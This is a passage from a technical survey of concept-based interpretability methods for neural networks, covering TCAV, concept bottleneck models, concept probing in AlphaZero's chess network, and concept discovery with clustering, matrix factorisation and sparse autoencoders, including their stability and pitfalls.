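The accuracy result is good evidence that some concepts have curved boundaries. The correlations are less informative, because the comparison favours TCAR. A TCAR score estimates the proportion of zebras that the layer represents as striped. It doesn't use a gradient, so it can be 1 even if stripes have no effect on the later layers. A TCAV score measures how the output responds to a concept. In the bird network, for example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. This would be an error in a description of crows, but the "crow" output can rise along a vector for yellow wings even if no crow has them.

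Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that if the kernel depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the activations leaves the explanation unchanged. Two networks whose activations differ only by a rotation would therefore get the same TCAR scores. They would also get the same TCAV scores if the linear classifier penalises squared weights, since the CAV and the gradient then rotate together. Both methods can give different scores if one network's activations are a stretched version of the other's.

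Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors grade the danger of such a cancer from 1 to 5, but this grade was not among the network's inputs. Classifiers trained on the last hidden layer recognised the grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and higher grades were associated with predictions of death. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. However, doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the inputs. A classifier trained directly on the inputs might therefore do equally well, so the accuracy alone does not show that the network computes the grade.

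### Concept bottleneck models

With TCAV, an analyst may find that a network has not encoded the concept. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by learning the concepts during training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes such a model as a network h(f(x)) in which the layer f(x) has one neuron per concept. To predict the severity of arthritis from an X-ray, f predicts concepts such as bone spurs, and h predicts the severity from those concepts alone.

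There are three ways to train such a model:

- In independent training, f learns to predict the concept labels, and h separately learns to predict the severity from the true labels.
- In sequential training, f learns first, and h then learns from f's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn together, and a weight λ sets the balance between errors on the concepts and errors on the severity.

All three had error rates comparable to those of ordinary networks. The main drawback of bottleneck models is that their training data needs concept labels, whereas a CAV needs only a small set of example pictures. In pathology, Innani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the extra labelling gives clinicians explanations they can check directly.

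The design also lets a person intervene. Suppose h computes severity = 1 + 2 × spurs + 1 × narrowing, and f outputs 0.1 for bone spurs and 0.8 for joint narrowing. The predicted severity is 2.0. A radiologist who can see spurs changes the 0.1 to 1, and the prediction becomes 3.8.

Such corrections do not always help. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that they generally worked best after independent training, probably because h had learned from true concept values, the kind a person supplies. On SkinCon, a set of skin images with concept labels, corrections made the final predictions worse under the other training schemes.

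One reason a correction can do harm is leakage, where a concept output carries information beyond the concept. Suppose the output for bone spurs is 0.91 in mild cases, 0.94 in moderate ones and 0.97 in severe ones. Rounded, each value correctly means "present", but the second decimal place also encodes severity, which h can use. If the radiologist replaces 0.97 with 1, the change removes that information.

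Joint training encourages this, because it rewards any output that improves the final prediction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models with only one concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained model predicted the target far better than a predictor given the concept's true value, so its single output must have carried information beyond the concept. The independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor.

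Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its output for "young". One test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) did this for agents in a simulated kitchen, and their performance fell very slightly, which suggests a little leakage.

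*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 before h uses them, which prevents leakage through the decimals. But according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), some leakage remains even with binary values. For instance, a model could convey that a case is severe by reporting bone spurs when there are none. Other designs add a side channel of unnamed activations next to the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as a direct route for leakage.

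A low leakage figure can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the information a predicted concept carries about the label beyond what its true value carries. In single training runs, leakage was 0.05 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.11 for ProbCBM, a probabilistic version, and only 0.002 for ECBM. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts explain little about its predictions.

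Two bottleneck models built with the same list of concepts share the concept names, so if neuron 5 stands for bone spurs in both, an analyst doesn't need to match their coordinates. The outputs may still carry different information. One model's output for bone spurs might also encode the severity of the arthritis, and the other's the type of X-ray machine, even if both are 95 per cent accurate at detecting bone spurs. An analyst could test this by passing the first model's concept outputs to the second model's h. If the predictions got much worse, the outputs would not be interchangeable despite their shared names.

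The same caution applies to CAVs with the same name in two ordinary networks. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues compare such CAVs by running the same test images through both networks, measuring how closely each image's activations align with the CAV in each network, and correlating the two sets of results.

### Following chess concepts through training

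Bottleneck models contain human concepts because people supplied the labels, and even ordinary image classifiers learn from categories that people chose. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether its network still learned to represent human chess concepts, and when. They published a revised, peer-reviewed version in 2022.

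Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, called the value. In play, AlphaZero combines the network with a search through possible moves, but the study examined the network alone. The network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a chess position. For instance, "has both bishops" is 1 or 0, while mobility is a graded score for how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation of a position combines many separate scores. The functions label positions automatically, so the researchers could use 100,000 positions from human games to fit each concept.

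For a graded concept c and the activations zₙ in position n, they used lasso regression to find the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σᵢ|wᵢ| + |b|)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts they used a logistic version. They scored the results on 30,000 held-out positions, using R-squared for graded concepts and accuracy for the others, rescaled so that 50 per cent correct counts as 0 and 90 per cent as 0.8. They repeated this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. This gave a grid of scores for each concept, with depth on one axis and training time on the other. The positions stayed the same throughout, so any change in the score reflects a change in the network.

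#### The controls

A high score does not by itself show that the network computes a concept. The number of pieces on the board, for example, is easy to read from a list of where the pieces stand. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on the raw input. If a concept scores 0.9 there and 0.9 in layer 10, the network has not made the concept any easier to read. The same comparison would help in the prostate example.

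The untrained network at step 0 is another baseline. Even random layers turn the input into a much larger set of numbers, which can make a concept easier to fit, so only the improvement over this baseline comes from training.

Finally, they replaced the concept with a random number for each position. The score was zero everywhere, whereas a regression flexible enough to fit anything would have fit these numbers too.

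A layer computes everything from its input, so it can make information about the position easier to extract but cannot add any. McGrath and colleagues therefore interpret a rise in R-squared as a rise in the information available to an observer who can use only linear functions.

#### When concepts became readable

For many concepts the scores stayed low in all layers until about 32,000 training steps. After that they rose quickly with depth and usually levelled off by layer 10. Stockfish's total score for a position could barely be read from the network early in training. This began to improve after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps the R-squared was above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. The score for whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if given the turn kept rising through the layers. Since this concept depends on a move that nobody has played yet, the network must look ahead to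 some extent without the search.

In the well-trained network, threats and imbalance (an assessment of which types of piece each side has) were most readable in an early layer, and their scores fell sharply after that. The later layers may discard this information or encode it in a non-linear form. Comparing two networks only at their last layers could therefore miss concepts that both had used earlier.

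A few concepts, many of them about pawns, could never be read from the network. The regression could be at fault. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that is active on the square of any queen that can be captured. The penalty on weights may make the regression use only the squares where such a queen is most common, so R-squared is below 1 even though the channel contains all the information.

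The regression's errors can be informative too. Twelve of its worst predictions of Stockfish's score were much more favourable to White than the actual score, and in all 12 positions White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during an exchange of pieces, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for the moves that follow. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network apparently has to account for the rest of the exchange.

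#### Does the network use them?

McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression in the other direction, predicting the network's value output from the concepts. The weights for material (the pieces each side has) and space were clearly non-zero from 2,000 training steps onward. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps but became substantial only from about 32,000, when these concepts also became readable from the activations. By 128,000 steps, the weights for individual pieces were close to the values chess players conventionally use.

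The network's play also provides evidence. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of the network before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material and that the version at 32,000 had a solid grasp. The later version won all 100 of their games.

All this makes it likely that the network relies on something close to human concepts, but the evidence is still correlational. A regression can find a property that merely accompanies the concept, and a held-out test doesn't help if the two also occur together in the test data. Rane and colleagues make the same objection to probes and CAVs in general. Changing the concept directly is difficult in chess, because changing one fact about a position usually changes others. If a queen shields its king, for example, moving the queen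 out of danger exposes the king to check.

The concepts appeared at very similar times and depths in a second training run with a different random seed. Rahman and colleagues found much less agreement between seeds for TCAV profiles. Networks can apparently learn the same human concepts on a similar schedule and still choose different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two strongly preferred another.

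The list of concepts was a limitation. Most scores stopped rising halfway through the network, so the later layers may compute things missing from the list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a follow-up study, argues that looking at a network through human knowledge limits what researchers can discover, and searches for concepts without naming them first. McGrath and colleagues had begun to do this by factorising the activations, but they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

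## Concepts discovered in the activations

The methods described so far cover only concepts that somebody thought to list. If a classifier recognises basketball by the players' jerseys, TCAV will not reveal this until someone collects pictures of jerseys. Discovery methods search the activations for recurring patterns. In this section, a concept is any such pattern, whether or not anyone can name it.

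### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which explains one class of an image classifier at a time. For the class "police van", an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Take 50 training images of police vans and cut each into small regions, called segments, at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image). The coarse segments tend to contain whole objects and the fine ones textures.
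2. Pad each segment with grey to the network's input size, run it through the network and record one layer's activations.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
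5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied this to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training images of basketball, and 48 contained a jersey.

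They also tested whether these concepts affect the output. After they removed the segments of the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the test images it had got right. In another test, they scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80 per cent of these images, so it apparently needs little information about how the parts fit together.

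The grey padding in ACE may bias the activations, since the network was not trained on such images. ACE also assigns each segment to only one cluster, so a segment showing a striped flank in dry grass has to count as either stripes or grass.

### One formula with different constraints

K-means is one of several ways to solve the same problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Each method approximates the activations A by the product of U, which holds the concept coefficients, and W, whose k rows are the concept vectors. It chooses U and W to minimise

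‖A − UW‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and UW. Researchers call W a dictionary. The methods differ in what they allow U and W to contain:

| Method | Constraint on U | Constraint on W |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | a single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | none |
| Principal component analysis | none | perpendicular rows of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (CRAFT) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
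| Sparse autoencoder | computed from A by a small network, few non-zero entries per row | none |

According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), concept bottleneck models fit into the same framework because their concept outputs are also non-negative coefficients.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three patches cut from zebra photographs show grass, stripes, and a striped flank in grass. With the concept vectors (4, 1) and (1, 2) as the rows of W, the factorisation is:

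| Patch | Activations (A) | Coefficient of (4, 1) | Coefficient of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (4, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Flank in grass | (5, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are U. The reconstruction is exact, since 1 × (4, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (5, 3). An analyst looking at the patches with the largest coefficients would probably call the concepts "grass" and "stripes".

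K-means with two clusters groups the flank with the grass, because the squared distance between them is 5, compared with 17 between the flank and the stripes. The centre of this cluster is (4.5, 2), so the total squared error is 2.5, and the description of the flank no longer includes stripes. Principal component analysis could reconstruct all three patches exactly, but it allows negative coefficients, so its concepts can cancel each other out. With fewer concepts than neurons, its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which a ReLU layer never produces.

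#### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find concepts. It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and cuts them into rectangular crops, which need no grey padding. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions, so a feature's location within a crop makes no difference. It then factorises the activations into far fewer concepts than there are neurons.

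For a new image with activations a, the method keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients u that minimise ‖a − uW‖². In the example, a patch with activations (4.25, 0) gets the coefficients (1, 0), which reconstruct it as (4, 1). A negative coefficient for stripes would make the fit perfect, but the coefficients must be non-negative.

CRAFT splits a concept that is hard to interpret into sub-concepts by taking the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. The researchers also used the method to explain why a ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in training pictures of people with shovels.

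#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients with a small network of its own:

u = σ(aE + b) and â = uW + c

E, W, b and c are learned, and σ is a non-linear function that sets most coefficients to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between a and its reconstruction â, and some versions add a penalty on the size of u. The TopK version keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, for example, (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4).

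A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more concepts than the layer has neurons, which fits the hypothesis that networks store features in superposition. Training scales well to large datasets, so one autoencoder can cover a whole dataset instead of a single class. Researchers who look for concepts in language models mostly use sparse autoencoders and call the concepts "features" or "latents".

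### Importance

Finding a concept in the activations does not show that the network's output depends on it, so discovery methods, like CAVs, need a separate measure of importance.

The simplest measure of a concept's importance is the rate at which the class output changes with the coefficient of concept i. By the chain rule, this equals ∇h · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the concept's row in W. This is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity with wᵢ in place of the CAV, computed at the reconstructed activations.

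CRAFT measures importance over larger changes. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of a concept is the share of the resulting output variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. Suppose the "zebra" logit for the flank patch is 2 × grass + 6 × stripes. The variances due to the two concepts are in the ratio 4 to 36, so the indices are 0.1 for grass and 0.9 for stripes. TCAV would count a positive sensitivity for both. But the Sobol index has no sign, so stripes would also get 0.9 if their weight were −6.

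The CRAFT study compared Sobol indices with TCAV by removing concepts in the order of importance each measure gave and recording how fast the output fell. It fell faster with Sobol indices. The 2023 framework includes a proof that, for the layer just before the output, several simple measures, such as coefficient times gradient, give the best possible order for this test. The logit at that layer is a sum with one term per concept, so ranking the concepts only requires comparing the terms.

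### Do people understand the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues showed about 30 people sets of six image segments, one of which did not belong. The participants identified it 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they had to describe a concept in one word, only 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

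In CRAFT's version of the intruder test, the odd crop came from another concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts identified it 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five crops. For sub-concepts the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the increase among non-experts was statistically significant.

Fel and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which people studied a classifier's decisions with explanations and then predicted its decisions on new images. Each score below is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score below 1 means the explanations made people's predictions less accurate.

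| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps of where each concept is | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that people can learn something about a network from discovered concepts. The advantage over saliency maps almost disappears for leaves, and for foxes people would have done better without any concepts.

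Maps showing where a concept is located help people interpret it. In the user study of *FaCT* (2025), they raised the ratings of concepts from earlier layers by about 0.5 points out of 5, and some concepts, such as upward-facing curves, made sense to people only with the maps. *ConEx* (2026) describes a study with 58 participants that compares people's descriptions of the same concept and of different concepts from one class. The second comparison is useful because people could agree perfectly by writing "dog" for the ears, the nose and the paws, but that name wouldn't distinguish the concepts.

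### The number of concepts and the missing remainder

The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which the activations don't determine. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters per class, but another clustering method they tried typically produced between 30 and 70. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, defaults to 10 clusters in a different layer of the network and lets the user change both settings. Too few clusters may group unrelated things together, while too many may split one concept, as when ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similar TCAV scores.

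In practice, the product UW also never reproduces A completely. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, using 2,000 concepts. A TopK autoencoder reached an R-squared of 0.895, while two variants of non-negative factorisation reached only 0.674 and 0.555. The concept coefficients omit whatever the network represents in the remainder, so comparing two networks by their coefficients will miss it.

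### Different runs give different dictionaries

Even with k fixed, the best W may not be unique. In the example with three patches, we can replace the grass vector (4, 1) with (1, 0) and keep the stripe vector. The grass coefficients become 3.5, 0 and 3.5, and the stripe coefficients become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The reconstruction is still exact and no entry is negative, but the grass patch now counts as partly striped. A concept's coefficients therefore depend on the other concepts in the dictionary as well as on its own vector.

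The archetypal study measured how much this matters in real networks by training each kind of dictionary four times with different random seeds. For each pair of runs, it matched the concepts as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity between matched vectors, so identical dictionaries would score 1.

| Method (on DINOv2) | R-squared | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.555 | 0.933 |
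| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on coefficients | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.893 | 0.927 |

Among the older methods, those with better reconstruction are less stable. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as meaning, roughly, that half the concepts reappear with a new seed and the other half are replaced. Stability is an average, so it could also be about 0.5 if every concept changed somewhat.

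Results from language models partly support the first reading. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most features either had a close counterpart in a second run or had none. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart was at least 0.7, both for the vector that detects the feature and for the vector that writes it back. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any one run probably misses concepts that a person would recognise.

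Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU rather than TopK, and they found in their own experiments that both choices raised the overlap. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency. They reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features with TopK autoencoders on a language model, so the low figures are not inevitable.

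#### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, but the two studies used different models, layers and matching rules.

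The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still degraded the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than switching off the stable ones.

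The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual vectors differed. Similarly, the two factorisations of the zebra patches use different pairs of vectors to describe the same activations. This overlap helps with comparisons between networks, because a regression can use many features at once and doesn't need them to match one by one. But the differences between individual vectors weaken the case for treating a single feature as a natural unit of the network.

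#### Two attempts at better dictionaries

The archetypal autoencoder in the table requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, though a relaxed version allows small departures. It is almost as stable as non-negative factorisation and reconstructs almost as well as the TopK autoencoder. Some of this stability arises because the constraint leaves less room for runs to differ, so it does not show that the concepts are right. Fel and colleagues therefore also used collages of four known objects and checked whether each object had its own concept. On DINOv2, the strict archetypal version identified the objects with 95 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for TopK. This is stronger evidence, although they set the number of concepts to the true number of objects, which an analyst would not normally know.

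Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, subtract the activations of randomly paired inputs, cluster the differences, and use the cluster centres as concept vectors, rather than learning concepts by reconstructing the activations. If only one picture is striped in many of the pairs, a cluster should form for stripes. For each of 874 labelled attributes, they tested how well the best single concept predicts the label. Their method came first on 13 of 20 tasks covering images, text and audio. On average, the archetypal autoencoder ranked slightly below the ordinary TopK version, so its greater stability didn't make it better at finding labelled attributes.

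Cornet and colleagues' method was also more consistent between runs than TopK in most of their tests. But a benchmark made of human labels can't measure whether a method finds real concepts that nobody has labelled, and finding those is the main reason to use concept discovery.

All these methods represent a concept by a single vector. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) instead define a concept as a curved surface in activation space. They found that this worked better than linear definitions in a test of comparisons between networks.

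### Names come last

The strongest examples of a discovered concept may fit several names. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that labelling them invites confirmation bias. Automatic labelling by a language model has a similar problem. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still received plausible explanations. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the concept.

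### A column of numbers

A concept does not need a name to be used in comparing networks. A column of U, such as 0, 1 and 1 for stripes in the three patches, is a list of numbers, so a regression can test whether another network's activations for the same patches predict it. Kondapaneni and colleagues predict columns of U rather than individual neurons because a separate result for every neuron would be too complex for a person to interpret. The choice of dictionary changes the numbers that the regression has to predict. The alternative factorisation, for example, gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the same stripe vector.

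## Why a concept vector can mislead

As in TCAV, the concepts here are properties that an analyst defines by labelled examples. A vector for a named concept can change between fits, just as a discovered dictionary can. It depends on the pictures and layer the analyst chooses, and on where the concept appears in the pictures. It may also respond to other concepts that often occur alongside the named one. A vector that detects a concept perfectly can still be a poor choice for changing it. All these faults can occur within a single network.

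### Different random examples

A TCAV score can change when the analyst refits the concept vector with new random pictures. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) shows how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random pictures, N, grows.

They measure the variability of a CAV by adding up the variances of its coordinates over repeated fits. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove under mild assumptions that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They derive similar results for support vector machines and for the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Their experiments, with up to 300 random examples per fit, agreed with the theory in image classifiers, a network that predicts income, and several language and vision-language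 models.

A photograph's sensitivity is the dot product of its gradient and the CAV, so the variance of the sensitivity also falls as 1/N. In most of the experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the CAVs became more stable.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose a photograph's sensitivity would be exactly zero with unlimited random pictures. With 100 random pictures, the fitted sensitivities might scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and with 10,000, the standard deviation would fall to 0.01. In both cases, about half of the fits give a positive number. TCAV counts only the sign, so a more precise CAV doesn't make this photograph's contribution any less random. All the photographs in a class also share the same CAV, so borderline photographs tend to change sign together and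 their errors don't average out. If a photograph's true sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign will settle with enough random pictures, but this may take far more than anyone uses.

To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting all the random pictures into one fit and using the mean difference, which varied least for a given amount of computing. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random pictures into several sets, fitting a CAV with each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of sets, which supports Kim and colleagues' practice of repeating the fit many times.

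### Counting votes by their strength

*α-TCAV* disputes the advice to divide the pictures, because each fit then has fewer examples and gives a noisier CAV. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when all the pictures are used in one fit. About 98 per cent of such fits would give the right sign. Dividing the pictures into five sets makes the standard deviation of each fit √5 times as large, and only about 81 per cent of the fits do. The average score therefore moves towards 0.5 and understates the effect.

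The alternative is to fit one CAV with all the pictures and replace each photograph's yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote(x) = Φ(κ · S(x) / σ(x))

Here S(x) is the sensitivity, and σ(x) estimates how much it would vary if the analyst repeated the fit with new examples. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. κ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero, and a very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. The score for the class is the average vote.

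The five zebra photographs in the earlier example had sensitivities of 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and 1.6. If σ is 0.4 for all of them and κ is 1, their votes are 0.93, 0.69, 0.40, 0.16 and 1.00. The smooth score is the average of these votes, 0.64, and the ordinary TCAV score is 0.6. If a new fit changes the third sensitivity from −0.1 to 0.1, the TCAV score rises to 0.8, while the smooth score rises only to 0.68.

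There are two recommended settings. With κ = 1, and if the errors are normally distributed, the vote is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same average as TCAV scores from s separate fits, with no more variance. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, the formulas give these variances:

| Method | Variance of the vote |
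|---|---|
| TCAV, one fit | 0.25 |
| TCAV, average of five fits | 0.05 |
| Smooth vote, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Smooth vote, κ = 1/2 (matches five fits) | 0.032 |

None of these numbers depends on N. As the fit improves, σ shrinks and the vote sharpens correspondingly, so smoothing makes the random outcome less extreme but does not remove the randomness.

In a test with ten attributes and ten bird species, the smooth score with the second setting varied least between fits, and ordinary TCAV varied most. All the scores became more stable with more examples, which is a better result for TCAV than Wenkmann and Garreau found. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it mainly helps with borderline cases.

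In the same test, the researchers computed two reference vectors for each attribute. One compared all the birds that had the attribute with all those that lacked it, and the other made this comparison within each species and averaged the results. The two could give quite different TCAV scores, because the first partly reflects which species tend to have the attribute. This is a more basic problem, and smoothing cannot correct it. With more examples, the fitted vectors become more similar, but they may still mix the attribute with the species.

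### Different concept examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that explanations changed a great deal when the concept examples came from a different dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau, discussing this result, add that concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity if they come from two different datasets. This is to be expected if each dataset's examples share something besides the concept. For example, pictures of stripes might also share fabric if they come from a clothing catalogue, or fur if they come from a wildlife collection.

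Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were used to explain. If zebras can be identified from a network's activations more reliably than stripes can, we should doubt that the network recognises zebras by first recognising stripes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This would rule out some weak explanations, but also many of the subtle signs that doctors care about.

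Someone who wants a particular result can also manipulate the scores through the inputs, by selecting or altering the pictures that go into them.

### Different layers

An analyst usually wants to know whether the network as a whole responds to stripes, but a CAV belongs to one layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can be equivalent. Let f compute the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's activations a. Vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

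f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

For a concept vector v₁ in one layer to be equivalent to a vector v₂ in a later layer, adding v₁ in the earlier layer must have the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that if the function f between the layers is smooth, this is possible only when f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at every step of length v₁. Real layers are very unlikely to have this form. For example, if a single neuron is followed by a ReLU and v₁ is 1, adding v₁ to a neuron value of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding it to a value of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ describes both changes.

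The researchers measured the mismatch between layers for stripes in a late part of a ResNet-50. CAVs from neighbouring layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but even a vector optimised for consistency left some mismatch. CAVs with the same name in two layers are therefore related but not interchangeable.

This can reverse a TCAV result. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a set of images they generated. Each image contains several shapes, and the researchers choose which colours, shapes and textures define each class. In a network trained on these images, crosses had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The CAVs for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer, so their accuracy did not reveal the reversal. In the ResNet-50, CAVs for stripes were more than 96 per cent accurate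 in all the layers tested, but only the CAV in the penultimate layer indicated that stripes matter for tigers and leopards.

Most results were more consistent than this. The layers were evenly split for 5.5 per cent of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 2.1 per cent in ImageNet. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23 per cent of combinations in Elements and 14 per cent in ImageNet. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers, which lets an analyst see the disagreement, but the analyst still has to decide which layer's result to rely on.

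### Different positions

Because TCAV flattens a convolutional layer's grid of activations, the CAV has separate weights for the left and right of the picture. If the stripes in the concept pictures are always on the left, the classifier can detect them from the left-hand activations alone, and its CAV will represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues check for this by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position. Suppose a layer has two positions with two channels each, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, so the lengths are 1 and 0. Changes to the right side of the picture then contribute nothing to the sensitivity, even if they would affect the output. In both Elements and ImageNet, when the concept was restricted to one part of the concept pictures, the CAVs had most of their weight in the corresponding positions. When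 the concept could appear anywhere, the weights were even on average, although individual CAVs could still be lopsided.

An analyst can also use this dependence on position to test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the picture. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles on the left of the picture. The CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while those for the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Averaging each channel over all positions, as Rahman and colleagues did for melanoma, makes CAVs independent of position but would also hide this difference between left and right.

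### Concepts that come together

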